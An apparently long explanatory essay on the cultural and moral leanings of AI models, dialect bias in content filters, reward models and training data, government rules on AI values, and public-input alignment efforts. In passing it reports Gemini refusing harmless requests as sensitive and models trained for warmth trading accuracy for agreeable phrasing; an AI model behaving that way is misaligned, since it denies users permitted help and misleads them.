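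*The Economist* tested a wider range of newer models in 2026, giving the World Values Survey to 25 of them, according to Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026). The survey's researchers map countries on two axes, one from traditional, religious values to secular ones, and the other from survival, which stresses basic collective needs, to self-expression and individualism. Condensed concepts' *Measuring the social, ethical, and political values of different AI models* quotes the article's headline, "AI models’ values are very different from most people’s". Most of the models were on the self-expression side, and many were in its secular corner, far from most countries.

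The models did not form a single cluster, however. According to *AI Worldviews*, a summary of the map, OpenAI's GPT-4o was almost in the same place as the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, which was far from the same company's later V4 Flash. A Google model and an Alibaba model were next to each other. The map is the best evidence that the Western leaning persists in 2026 models, because Zewail's team tested mainly the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generations and the newest models in the Chinese–American comparison date from 2025. *The Economist*'s article appeared by July, so it doesn't cover models released since then.

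A model can be closer to Americans than to Chinese people and still differ from the typical American. *Differences in the Moral Foundations* (2025) found that most of the recent models it tested gave more weight to care and fairness than a representative sample of Americans did. *AI Psychometrics* found the opposite in a set of older models, which put more stress on authority, loyalty and purity than politically moderate Americans did, a pattern the researchers associate with conservative views. That study used an earlier version of the questionnaire, but the contrast is still a reason not to treat any of these profiles as a permanent feature of language models.

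### One model in many languages

A multilingual model might answer more like Arabic speakers when asked in Arabic, because it learned the language from texts they wrote. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, tested this with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They asked it ten times in each language how justifiable each of 13 actions was, using actions that appear in both the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. For countries with several languages, they weighted the answers by the share of respondents who took the survey in each. In Nigeria's score, for example, the English answers counted for 55%, Hausa for 28%, Yoruba for 14% and Igbo for 3%.

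The model's answers changed with the language, but the languages that produced similar answers did not clearly belong to the same families. Its answers matched those of the local population most closely in English-speaking and Western European countries. They also differed less between WEIRD and other countries than people's answers did.

Part of this convergence may come from the study's design. Answers in English made up 86% of Kenya's score, and the same answers represented Britain and the United States. The model could not have matched all three countries unless they agreed with one another. This overlap doesn't explain the weak agreement in countries such as Japan, whose language no other country in the study shares.

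The model condemned cheating on taxes, dodging fares and taking bribes in almost every language, much more firmly than people do. On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, its answers clustered in the range typical of WEIRD countries. The paper is inconsistent about how these answers compare with the views of people outside WEIRD countries. Its results section describes the model as more restrictive, but its discussion notes that people in WEIRD countries accept these behaviours more, which would make the model more permissive. The finding that the model's answers fell in a narrower range than people's is therefore firmer than any finding about whether they were more restrictive or more permissive. People nearly everywhere reject political violence, but the model's answers on it varied more between countries than people's did, and many fell in the middle of the scale.

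A larger evaluation, *EvalMORAAL* (2025), reports progress in matching models' moral judgements to people's, but also a continuing gap between regions.

None of the 13 actions concerns what adult children owe their parents. Dolan comes closest to the case of the daughter whose mother wants her to move home, and warns that a mental health chatbot trained on Western norms might put individual boundaries before family loyalty, against the values of many East Asian users. This risk is a reasonable inference from the surveys, but none of these studies tested such advice.

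### Do all models put care first?

Models that overestimate how much people value care may also rate it highly in their own moral judgements. In *The Morality of Probability*, O'Doherty, Weinrauch and colleagues (2025) gave six models 18 dilemmas on subjects such as health, climate and national security. Four of the models were American (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3-mini and Microsoft's Phi-4) and two were Chinese (DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1). Each dilemma had five possible outcomes, each written to express one moral theory. The models scored how moral each outcome was from 0 to 100.

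| Outcome based on | Average score |
|---|---|
| Care: relationships, empathy and attention to context | 88.6 |
| Virtue: good character | 87.7 |
| Utilitarianism: the greatest happiness overall | 85.5 |
| Deontology: universal moral rules | 81.5 |
| Libertarianism: self-ownership and freedom from interference | 61.0 |

Care ranked first on average, but it led virtue by less than one point. Phi-4 ranked utilitarian outcomes first, virtue second and care third, at 83.5. The models agreed more clearly on libertarian outcomes, which all six ranked last.

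The models' ordering of the moral theories also depended on the task, so a model can evidently score caring outcomes highly and still choose something else. When the models ranked the outcomes instead of scoring them, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 put the utilitarian outcome first more often than the caring one. When they wrote their own "most moral" solutions and rated how well these fitted each theory, the average rating was 77.0 for utilitarianism and 72.5 for care.

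The study has no human answers for comparison, so it cannot show that models value care more than people do. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, generated the dilemmas, and O'Doherty and colleagues admit that this may have given the dilemmas a Western slant. The libertarian outcomes may have scored badly because Claude made them sound harsh.

### Where does the Western leaning come from?

Researchers have proposed three main sources of cultural bias in models' moral judgements: the large share of English and Western text in pretraining, the people who rate replies, and the examples used in instruction tuning. Atari suspects that the bias comes from both the data and the later process of making models polite and safe, which often relies on Western reviewers.

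The evidence for pretraining is the most direct. In *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026) found that the output of an early version of GPT-3 already drifted towards American values. Raters could not have caused this, because the model had not yet gone through the heavy fine-tuning that later assistants received. The difference between Llama and Gemma models over words for agency and communion also existed before any reward training. Zewail's team also found that models may be more accurate about countries with greater press freedom, such as the Netherlands and Sweden. A free press puts more honest text about a country online, but these countries are also rich and Western, so the correlation doesn't show that press freedom is the cause.

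The Chinese models' leaning is easier to explain by their training data than by the choice of raters. China's government requires companies to build socialist values into their models, and Chinese companies have little reason to prefer American raters. If raters were the main cause, the Chinese models should have answered much more like Chinese people than the American models did. They may instead have learned from much the same web text as the American models. They may also have learned from American models directly, if those models wrote some of their instruction-tuning examples. Haslett and colleagues did not test either explanation.

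Pretraining is unlikely to be the whole cause. In experiments by Bhatia and colleagues, instruction tuning quickly shifted a small Llama model's positions on immigration. *The Economist*'s map also places two DeepSeek models far apart, which would be odd if the web text that all developers use determined a model's values. To separate the causes, researchers would have to tune copies of one pretrained model on examples and ratings from different countries, and survey each copy before and after every stage. The studies of national values described here all compare models that differ in several of these respects at once.

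### How stable are the answers?

Small changes to a question can change a language model's answer, whereas a person who calls divorce justifiable will usually say the same tomorrow, even if the answers are listed in another order. *Break the Checkbox* (Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou) found that reordering the choices in the World Values Survey led models to answer inconsistently. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, describes a study in which models answered "no" to moral dilemmas more often than "yes", even when two versions of a dilemma were logically identical. Such a model might answer "no" both when a daughter asks whether she should move in with her mother and when she asks whether she should stay where she is. A researcher who asked only the first question would conclude that the model valued independence.

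Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, made the most general objection. They tested three assumptions behind these surveys:

1. A model's cultural leaning is a property of the model and does not depend on how researchers ask.
2. Agreement with a culture on some issues predicts agreement on others.
3. Instructions can reliably make a model represent a particular culture.

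All three failed in Khan and colleagues' experiments. Answers changed with the format, agreement on one set of issues did not reliably predict agreement on another, and models responded erratically when told to take a cultural perspective. The experiments also showed that a narrow choice of tests could misrepresent a model's cultural leanings.

O'Doherty and colleagues report reliability above 0.98 across their ten runs, but this doesn't answer the objection, because every run used the same wording. A tendency to favour the first option on a list, for example, would recur each time.

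The objection applies most to the precise positions of models on *The Economist*'s map, where two models could be neighbours because of how they respond to a rating scale. Care's top ranking in *The Morality of Probability* is also fragile, since it changed when the task did. Vicario and colleagues tested one model with one wording per language, so their findings on particular subjects need repeating.

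The evidence for a broader leaning towards Americans is stronger. Haslett and colleagues found it in models from many companies, on two surveys with different scales and in two languages, after removing any general tendency towards high or low numbers. They didn't reorder the choices, but random instability would tend to pull models in different directions, not all towards Americans. Zewail's team found larger errors for sub-Saharan Africa than for the West in two moral frameworks, which a quirk of format that added half a point to every prediction could not explain by itself.

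Question format can still affect the size of these gaps. Pandey, Saha and Choudhury point out in *To Generate or Discriminate?* that when a model answers badly in the role of someone from a given group, researchers cannot easily tell whether the cause is bias or a badly designed task. Kabir and colleagues found that models agreed more with human cultures when the models were not forced to choose from a list. Multiple-choice surveys may therefore make models look more foreign to some users than they would in ordinary conversation.

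### Is a national average the right aim?

Accuracy is the right standard for a model asked to predict what people believe. It is less clear that a model's own judgements should match the average view in the user's country.

A country's average answer to a moral question may match the views of very few people. If half the population thinks divorce is never justifiable (1) and half thinks it always is (10), the average is 5.5, and a model that gives this answer agrees with nobody. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale) avoids this problem by comparing the spread of a model's answers with the spread in the population. But a user gets one reply at a time, so even a model with exactly the right spread would give some people advice that fits the views of others in their country instead of their own.

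National averages can also represent individuals poorly where opinion is less divided. On the questionnaire about the six values, the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese participants. A model that reproduced the Chinese average perfectly would therefore have appeared to lean slightly towards Americans. All 20 models leaned further towards Americans than such a model would have, so this effect does not fully account for the main finding.

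In *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025) reject nationality as a stand-in for culture. They borrow the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's example of a twitch and a wink, which are the same movement of the eyelid but mean different things. Similarly, survey answers and preferences between two replies record what a person chose but not what the choice meant to them. Orlowski and colleagues conclude that cultural alignment exists only in particular conversations, when a reply fits the user's context and intent. They recommend defining a narrow setting for each system and having people from that setting judge its replies.

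This fits the daughter's case well, because her family matters more than her nationality. If she mentions that her brothers have already refused to help, that should affect the reply more than any national average. But the argument isn't a good reason for developers to stop using surveys. Studying conversations one at a time would not have shown that models from China and the United States lean in the same direction.

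Matching a model to local opinion also raises a moral objection. The World Values Survey asks whether homosexuality is justifiable, and in many countries the average answer is low. A gay teenager there, using a model matched to those averages, would read that the majority is right about him. People who accept this objection want models to follow some other standard, at least on questions of basic rights. They then have to defend that standard to users who don't share it, and Western developers' belief in it is a poor defence. Bribery is a less painful example. GPT-4o-mini's answers condemned it more firmly than most populations did, and few people would want developers to correct that mismatch.

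### Writing with suggestions from another culture

Surveys show what models answer, but not whether those answers change what people do. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested for such an effect with 118 people from India and the United States. Participants wrote short texts on topics from their own culture, some with suggestions from an AI system as they typed and some without.

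The suggestions made writing more efficient for Americans than for Indians. They also led the Indian participants to write in a more Western style, which changed both what they wrote and how they expressed it, and made their writing less distinctive.

Accepting a suggested phrase is easier than accepting advice, because the writer only has to press a key, so the effect may not occur with an assistant that tells someone what to do about her mother. The experiment also measured writing rather than moral beliefs, so an Indian participant who accepted a Western phrase about a festival may not have changed how they thought about it.

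## What has gone wrong when inclusion was built in?

Several deliberate attempts to build inclusion into AI systems ended up misrepresenting or excluding people. One difficulty is that inclusion can be measured in several ways, and raising one measure can lower another. A developer can count who appears in a system's output, compare how well the system works for different groups, or check how much of each group's speech the filters let through.

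Suppose a developer has 1,000 forum posts for training a model. Members of a minority wrote 100 of them, and 40 of the other 900 insult that minority. The developer deletes every post containing a word that bigots use as an insult and members of the group use among friends. This removes 36 of the 40 insults, but also 45 of the group's own posts. In the 919 posts left, the share of insults has fallen from 4% to about 0.4%, but the group's share has also fallen, from 10% to about 6%, so the model has fewer examples of how members of the group write. The filter can look like a success if the developer reports only the drop in insults.

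### Gemini's historical pictures

In February 2024 Google launched a feature that let Gemini, its AI assistant, make pictures of people. Users soon posted historically inaccurate results, including racially diverse groups of Nazi-era German soldiers and non-white Founding Fathers of the United States (MobileSyrup, 2024). According to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*, the pictures often downplayed or left out white people. Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people about three weeks after the launch.

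*Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024) is Google's explanation, written by Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president. He wrote that Google wanted the feature to work for users all over the world, and that someone who asks for football players, or for a person walking a dog, probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity. Google had therefore tuned the feature to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended, and refused some harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive.

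The original aim was reasonable. A request for football players doesn't specify their ethnicity, so the system has to choose, and varying it is better than always repeating the most common type in the training pictures. A request for a German soldier in 1943 doesn't mention ethnicity either, but the date and the army largely settle it. A rule that varies people's appearance whenever the user hasn't specified it treats both requests the same way, because it doesn't take history into account. A simple test that counts skin tones in 100 pictures would also have missed the mistake, since the soldiers would score as well as the football players.

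The pictures were also a poor kind of inclusion. A picture of a Black man in a Nazi uniform adds to the number of Black people depicted, but it places him in the army of a regime that persecuted Black people.

Raghavan did not explain how the tuning worked, so outsiders cannot tell from his account whether the fault lay in the model's training or in instructions that Google added to users' requests. He promised extensive testing before the feature returned. In August 2024, Google began letting users generate pictures of people again with a newer image model called Imagen 3, starting with paying subscribers.

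### A list of bad words

Earlier attempts to protect minorities removed text, and some of them removed the minorities' own writing. The best-documented example is the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, a collection of web pages that Google researchers made from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. To remove offensive material, they discarded every page that contained any word on a blocklist originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions.

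*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared the collection with a version that had not gone through the blocklist, using software that estimates which variety of English a text is in. One variety, African American English, is a group of dialects with their own grammar, used by many but not all Black Americans and by some other people. The blocklist removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in English associated with Hispanic Americans, compared with 6.2% of those in English associated with white Americans.

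Much of the discarded text was not obscene. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages by topic, and only 31% fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups concerned medicine, law or politics. Words for sexual orientations, such as "gay" and "lesbian", were more closely linked to removal than words for races or ethnic groups. In a sample of removed pages that the researchers read, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were harmless. The filter correctly removed most of these pages, but it also removed discussions of same-sex marriage.

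A later study suggests that the blocklist was only part of the problem. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, searched 12 collections of training text for African American English. It made up 0.07% of the pages in C4, and only 0.11% without the blocklist. The everyday speech of Black Americans is rare on the web pages that developers collect, and changing a filter cannot add text that was never collected. Newer filters, which use models instead of word lists, make the shortage worse. Of the 16 that Deas and colleagues tested, 13 were more likely to remove African American English than the English associated with white Americans.

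Their study also casts doubt on the exact figures, including the 42%. Three native speakers of African American English read 1,054 of the C4 pages that the software had assigned to the dialect. Even among the texts that the software rated at least 90% likely to be in the dialect, the readers found features of it in only 23%. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The blocklist also did some of what its makers wanted, since the readers found a smaller share of stereotyped or inappropriate text in the filtered version. But they hardly agreed on which texts were stereotyped, so a developer would have trouble finding a rule that removes the caricatures and keeps the dialect.

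### When raters mistake a dialect for an insult

Many filters rely on a classifier, a small model that learns from people's labels which texts are offensive. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two widely used sets of labelled tweets. In one, with about 25,000 tweets, the "offensive" label correlated at 0.42 with the estimated probability that a tweet was in African American English. The researchers trained a classifier on this set and compared its results for two varieties of English.

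| | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets labelled correctly | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| Other tweets wrongly labelled offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |

The classifier works better for speakers of African American English by the first measure but far worse by the second. Both results are possible because raters had labeled most of the tweets in this dialect offensive. If 95 out of 100 tweets have that label, a classifier that calls all 100 offensive is 95% accurate but wrong about the other five. A company that compared only accuracy would conclude that the classifier treats the dialect's speakers no worse than anyone else.

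The 46.3% includes some hateful tweets that the classifier called offensive, which counted as errors because hate speech was a separate category in this set. But a second set of about 100,000 tweets showed a similar gap. The classifier trained on it wrongly called tweets abusive 26% of the time in African American English and 4.5% of the time in white-aligned English, although its accuracy was almost the same for both.

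The labels were part of the problem. Perspective, a toxicity detector from Google's parent company, had learned from crowdworkers' labels. It gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6%, although speakers of African American English understand the first as a harmless way of saying the second.

Sap and colleagues tested whether more context would change raters' judgments by asking crowdworkers about 1,351 tweets. Workers given no context judged tweets in African American English potentially offensive to someone 42.5% of the time. This fell to 33.1% among workers told the tweet's dialect, and to 30.1% among those asked to consider the author's likely race. The lower figures are not necessarily the right ones, because some workers may have held back for fear of seeming prejudiced.

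In a later study by the same research group, *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), 641 Americans rated 15 posts and answered questions about their beliefs. People who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were much less likely to call anti-Black posts racist, with a correlation of −0.57. They were also slightly more likely to call posts in African American English racist, but the correlation was only 0.09, so these beliefs explained less than 1% of the variation in those ratings. Black and white raters did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the African American English posts.

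In a second experiment with 571 posts, some of them vulgar, politically conservative raters judged posts in the dialect more harshly. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports both findings about racist beliefs without mentioning how unequal they are. The difference matters because a developer could get better labels for anti-Black posts by looking at raters' attitudes, but replacing white raters with Black ones might do little for posts in dialect, where telling raters what they are reading had a clearer effect.

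### Making a model less toxic

Developers have used the same kind of labels to stop language models from producing abuse. Xu, Pathak and colleagues applied four methods to GPT-2 in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021). One continued the model's training on harmless comments only. The other three used a second model to steer GPT-2 away from toxic words as it generated text, or to pick the least toxic of ten attempts.

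All four methods reduced toxicity. The researchers also measured perplexity, which is higher when the model predicts a text less well. One of the steering methods multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English, but by 4.3 on harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Another steering method had an adjustable strength. With the strength set to zero, GPT-2's perplexity on African American English was already about three times its perplexity on white-aligned English, and at the strongest setting tested it was almost 400 times as high.

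Crowdworkers also noticed the damage. They compared GPT-2's continuations of 100 half-tweets with those of the detoxified models and found that every detoxified model strayed further from the topic when the half-tweet was in African American English.

Xu and colleagues trace this to two faults in the labelled data. Raters who don't know the dialect mistake it for abuse, and the names of minority groups appear often in toxic comments because much real abuse is aimed at those groups. A model that learns from such data to avoid toxicity also learns to avoid the dialect and the names. GPT-2 is long out of date, and we can't infer much from its results about the size of the effect in current assistants, but developers still train filters and reward models on people's labels.

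### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Reward models show some of the same weakness. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used a set of rules to convert 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply, into African American English. They checked how often 17 reward models still gave the better reply the higher score. All 17 did worse in the dialect, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. One model scored a refusal above a reply that gave away the number when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but reversed that ranking when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

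It is less certain that reward models give lower scores because of the dialect itself. All 17 scored the original replies higher than the versions converted by rule into African American English, but this may reflect awkward writing, since speakers of the dialect had rated the naturalness of such text at only about three out of five. When Mire and colleagues used 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written or translated, six models scored the mainstream version higher, nine scored the African American English higher, and two showed no significant difference. These pairs are also an imperfect test, because they came without prompts.

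Filters for image generators can wrongly block harmless prompts more often in some dialects of English than in others. In *Not Safe for All* (2026), Kim, Choi and Kim used a language model to rewrite 4,616 prompts in five dialects of English. One freely available filter wrongly blocked 15.6% of the harmless prompts in standard English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English, which many Mexican Americans speak. It rated the toxicity of a prompt describing a laptop on an unmade bed at 0.07 in standard English and 0.69 in African American English. But it blocked fewer harmless prompts in Jamaican English than in standard English, and about the same number in Indian English.

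OpenAI's moderation tool almost never blocked harmless prompts in any dialect, but it caught 30% of the harmful prompts in standard English, 27% in African American English and 25% in Jamaican English. The first filter would therefore be too strict for speakers of African American English, while OpenAI's would protect them slightly less than speakers of standard English. A single score for fairness to dialects would hide this difference. Kim and colleagues also added random typing errors that changed the prompts about as much as the dialects did. These errors had little effect on the first filter's false alarms, so it was probably reacting to the dialect and not just to unusual spelling. No native speakers checked the rewritten prompts, which limits what the study can show about real users.

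A model can also speak well of a group while being prejudiced against people who use its dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) recounts research by Hofmann and colleagues in which language models spoke relatively well of African Americans when a text mentioned race, but judged people negatively when only their dialect suggested their race. A developer who tested these models by putting the words "Black" and "white" into questions would have missed this prejudice.

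Deciding which dialect a model should reply in is harder. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six freely available models and found that they tended to continue in standard English even when the preceding text was in African American English. Double negatives such as "ain't nobody" had the strongest effect. If the woman whose mother wants her to move home asked for help with a text message to her mother, a draft in standard English might sound cold or unlike her. But Deas and colleagues cite research in which African American users preferred chatbots that write standard English. People may want an assistant to understand their dialect without imitating it, so a model that always replied in the user's dialect would score higher on one measure of inclusion but annoy many of those users.

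### One word with several meanings

In each of these cases, developers used a surface feature as a proxy. Gemini's tuning relied on people's appearance, the C4 blocklist on single words, and the classifiers on whatever words and spellings raters had associated with abuse. Warmth training failed in a similar way when models learned agreeable phrases at the expense of accuracy. With inclusion, the feature's meaning also depends on who is speaking, to whom and where. For example, a slur that is an attack when a stranger says it may be a greeting between friends who belong to the group it targets.

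*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* cites Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021), who ran a widely used toxicity detector on the tweets of prominent American drag queens. The detector rated a significant number of their accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Drag queens often trade mock insults as a form of affection, while a white nationalist can argue politely that other people should lose their rights.

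More context would help, but a filter that allowed a word only to members of a group would need information about who belongs to it, and anyone could claim to belong. Dodge and colleagues consider it both infeasible and ethically questionable to work out the identity of a web page's author.

Without identifying the speaker, developers can still tell raters which dialect they are reading and train filters on more harmless examples from each dialect. Kim and colleagues tested the second remedy. A filter trained only on standard English was 95% accurate on average but 68% accurate for the group it served worst. When they trained it on the same amount of data, split equally among all six varieties, it was almost perfect for every group. The same language model wrote the dialect prompts for both training and testing, so the filter would probably be less accurate with real people, but the gap seems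 to come from the lack of dialect in the training data. The remedy only works for groups that the developer has thought to include.

### Governments and the values of AI systems

Gemini's pictures also became evidence in a political dispute about who may define inclusion. In July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order on the language models that federal agencies buy. It calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies in AI. Its first example is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers. The order blames training that put DEI before accuracy, while Raghavan blamed a failure to allow for exceptions. Google chose diversity as a goal, but nothing in its account suggests that it wanted historically false pictures.

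The order tells agencies to buy only models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires accuracy, objectivity and openness about uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. Companies can meet the second requirement largely by disclosing information such as a model's standing instructions or evaluations, and they don't have to hand over the model itself. If an agency cancels a contract because a company broke these terms and didn't correct the problem, the company pays for removing the model.

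The Office of Management and Budget issued the guidance for agencies in December 2025. It relies mainly on company documents, such as usage policies and model descriptions. Under the order, agencies then had 90 days to adopt their own procedures.

Supporters of the order have a good case on accuracy. A government that uses AI to inform the public should not buy a system that invents history, whatever the motive. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) presents the order as protection against biased answers. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) notes that the order is limited to federal purchases and accepts that the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market. Trump was less cautious at the signing, where he said that Americans do not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in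 AI models.

Critics object that the order is vague and takes a side. Brookings, a Washington research institute, asks what freedom from DEI means in practice, since it surely cannot mean that algorithms must favour discrimination. The order's definition of DEI includes the suppression of facts about race or sex, which few people would defend, but also the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Many social scientists would dispute the order's judgement that these concepts are dogma.

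The order may be hard to apply, as the dialect filters show. A developer who adds harmless examples of African American English to a filter's training data could be accused of manipulating racial representation. The developer could reply that the filter was wrong about harmless sentences and is now more accurate, as truth-seeking requires. The neutrality principle also covers only judgements that developers build in intentionally. Models pick up many of their leanings from web text without anyone choosing them, and a developer who leaves such a leaning alone may be safer under this principle than one who tries to correct it.

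China's rules go much further. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, require companies that offer such services to the public to uphold "core socialist values". They prohibit content that incites people to overthrow the state or harms national unity. They also require companies to take steps against discrimination by ethnicity, religion, sex, age and other characteristics, so they do require inclusion, but within limits the government sets. The government defends these limits as necessary for national security and social stability. Critics regard them as censorship, because users who disagree with the government about Chinese politics cannot expect the model to express their views.

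The American order is milder than China's rules because companies can still sell any model to private customers, and because it calls for disclosure where China prohibits content. In both countries, however, officials decide which values count as neutral or correct. They may have limited power over a model's other judgements. The Chinese models that Haslett and colleagues tested still answered moral surveys more like Americans than like Chinese people, and a rule written with politics in mind may have little effect on a model's advice to a daughter about her mother.

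## Can consulting more people correct the calibration?

Governments have begun to set values for AI systems by decree, while some companies have tried asking the public. If a scale of care or inclusion is wrong because a few contractors and employees set it, the obvious remedy is to ask more people. Whether this works depends on who takes part, what options they have, how the company combines their answers, and whether the model then behaves differently.

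### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, trained what they believe was the first language model to follow principles from the public. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how they recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region. The team used Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method in which a model does much of the work of human labellers by comparing pairs of replies against written principles.

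Participants voted on Polis, an online platform where people agree or disagree with short statements. The researchers supplied 21 statements as examples, and participants could add their own after casting 30 votes. Participants contributed 1,127 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and insults, along with proposals that could not be implemented through principles alone, such as having the AI report crimes. This left 275 statements.

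To choose among them, Huang and colleagues used a measure called group-aware consensus. Polis's method sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to their votes, and each statement's score was

score = (share of group 1 that agrees) × (share of group 2 that agrees)

Suppose group 1 is twice as large as group 2, and 95% of it likes a statement that only 40% of group 2 likes. About 77% of all participants like the statement, but it scores only 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. The researchers worked down from the highest score until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. That put the cut-off at 0.723, so a statement equally popular in both groups needed about 85% support in each.

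Finally, they reworded the statements as instructions, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. Everything else about the two models was the same, including the human ratings for helpfulness, so the public's input replaced only part of what had shaped the model.

About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's constitution placed more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour than forbade bad behaviour. The two models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics. On BBQ, a test of whether a model fills gaps in a question with stereotypes, the model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions, and the reduction was comparatively large for disability.

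This is a good result for inclusion, but it may reflect a greater tendency to withhold judgment rather than more fairness to particular groups. The public's model was more likely to decline to give opinions, and when a question leaves out the relevant facts, the unbiased answer is that nobody can tell.

Because of the same reluctance, on a test of political opinions the public's model matched Americans' views slightly less well than the other model did, by two or three percentage points across the political spectrum. Participants had asked for an impartial assistant, and such an assistant doesn't answer surveys as they do. What people believe differs from how they want an AI system to behave, so a model can follow the public's wishes and still look unrepresentative on a survey of values.

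Participants mostly agreed with one another. On the median statement, the shares who agreed and disagreed were 75 percentage points apart. But it is easy to agree that an AI should be respectful. A model that faithfully follows this principle could give the woman whose mother wants her to move home either reply A, about her right to set limits, or reply B, about her duty to family.

The sample excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because such people had given poor data in a trial run. In March 2023 only 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT, so this filter could have excluded a large minority. The recruitment company's tools also did not allow quotas for race.

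### OpenAI's panel in 19 countries

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a less American panel of about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, including Mexico, South Africa, India, Kenya and Japan. About a third lived in the United States. Participants had to read English but could explain their choices in their own languages.

Each participant looked at 5 to 20 requests on which people might reasonably disagree and ranked four possible replies to each, without reading the Model Spec. A reasoning model then ranked the same replies by applying the Model Spec, so OpenAI could compare the model's rankings with the participants'.

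The two agreed about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and the disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. The 80% is weaker evidence for the document than it seems, because some of the agreement may come from the reasoning model's earlier training. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had already learned from human preferences, which probably affected how it read the rules. Another model could have read the same rules differently.

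OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a model looked for patterns in them, drafted new rules and tested whether the rules brought the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read the participants' reasons and drafted the changes. In one conversation, the researcher noticed that participants would want the assistant to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent, and the automated method missed this. This kind of attentiveness matters for care, but no researcher could read a million participants' reasons so closely.

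OpenAI adopted some proposals as clarifications or changes of principle, deferred others, and refused some on principle or because they were impractical. It was less willing to change rules higher in the Model Spec's hierarchy, where its own limits override users' wishes. Its reasons for caution are partly sound. Someone who ranks four replies to one request cannot see whether a looser rule on political persuasion would allow large-scale manipulation, and participants who judged erotic content did not have to weigh it against children's safety. But OpenAI alone decided when such reasons outweighed the panel's wishes, and it did not ask participants whether the final wording matched what they had meant.

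### Criteria rated from −10 to 10

A ranking shows which reply someone preferred but not why. OpenAI's researchers had also collected reasons in a more usable form, which they released in January 2026. In *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), participants ranked the replies to a request, then rated six criteria for a good reply, each from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also write and rate their own criteria, which nobody else rated. After cleaning, the dataset contained 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria.

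The researchers published two versions. The full version keeps all usable criteria, including those that conflict. For each request, the core version keeps up to four highly rated criteria that are meant to be compatible.

In the full version, each criterion that a reply satisfies adds its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rated 8 on average adds 8 × 2 = 16 points, and one that a single participant wrote and rated 10 adds 10 × 1 = 10, so a lone participant keeps a good deal of influence. The averaging is a bigger problem. If half the panel rates "stress her duty to her mother" 8 and the other half rates it −8, the average is zero, the same as if nobody cared. The core version would probably drop this criterion and keep ones that everybody likes, such as acknowledging that she feels torn, which both replies already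 do.

Hitzig and colleagues warn that the core version often reflects the dominant views in their panel. One request was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. The full list includes one criterion for giving the Islamic context that explains the practice and another for avoiding moral or religious commentary. The core list omits both, and its criteria are a neutral tone, cited advantages, simple analogies and a mention of gender equality.

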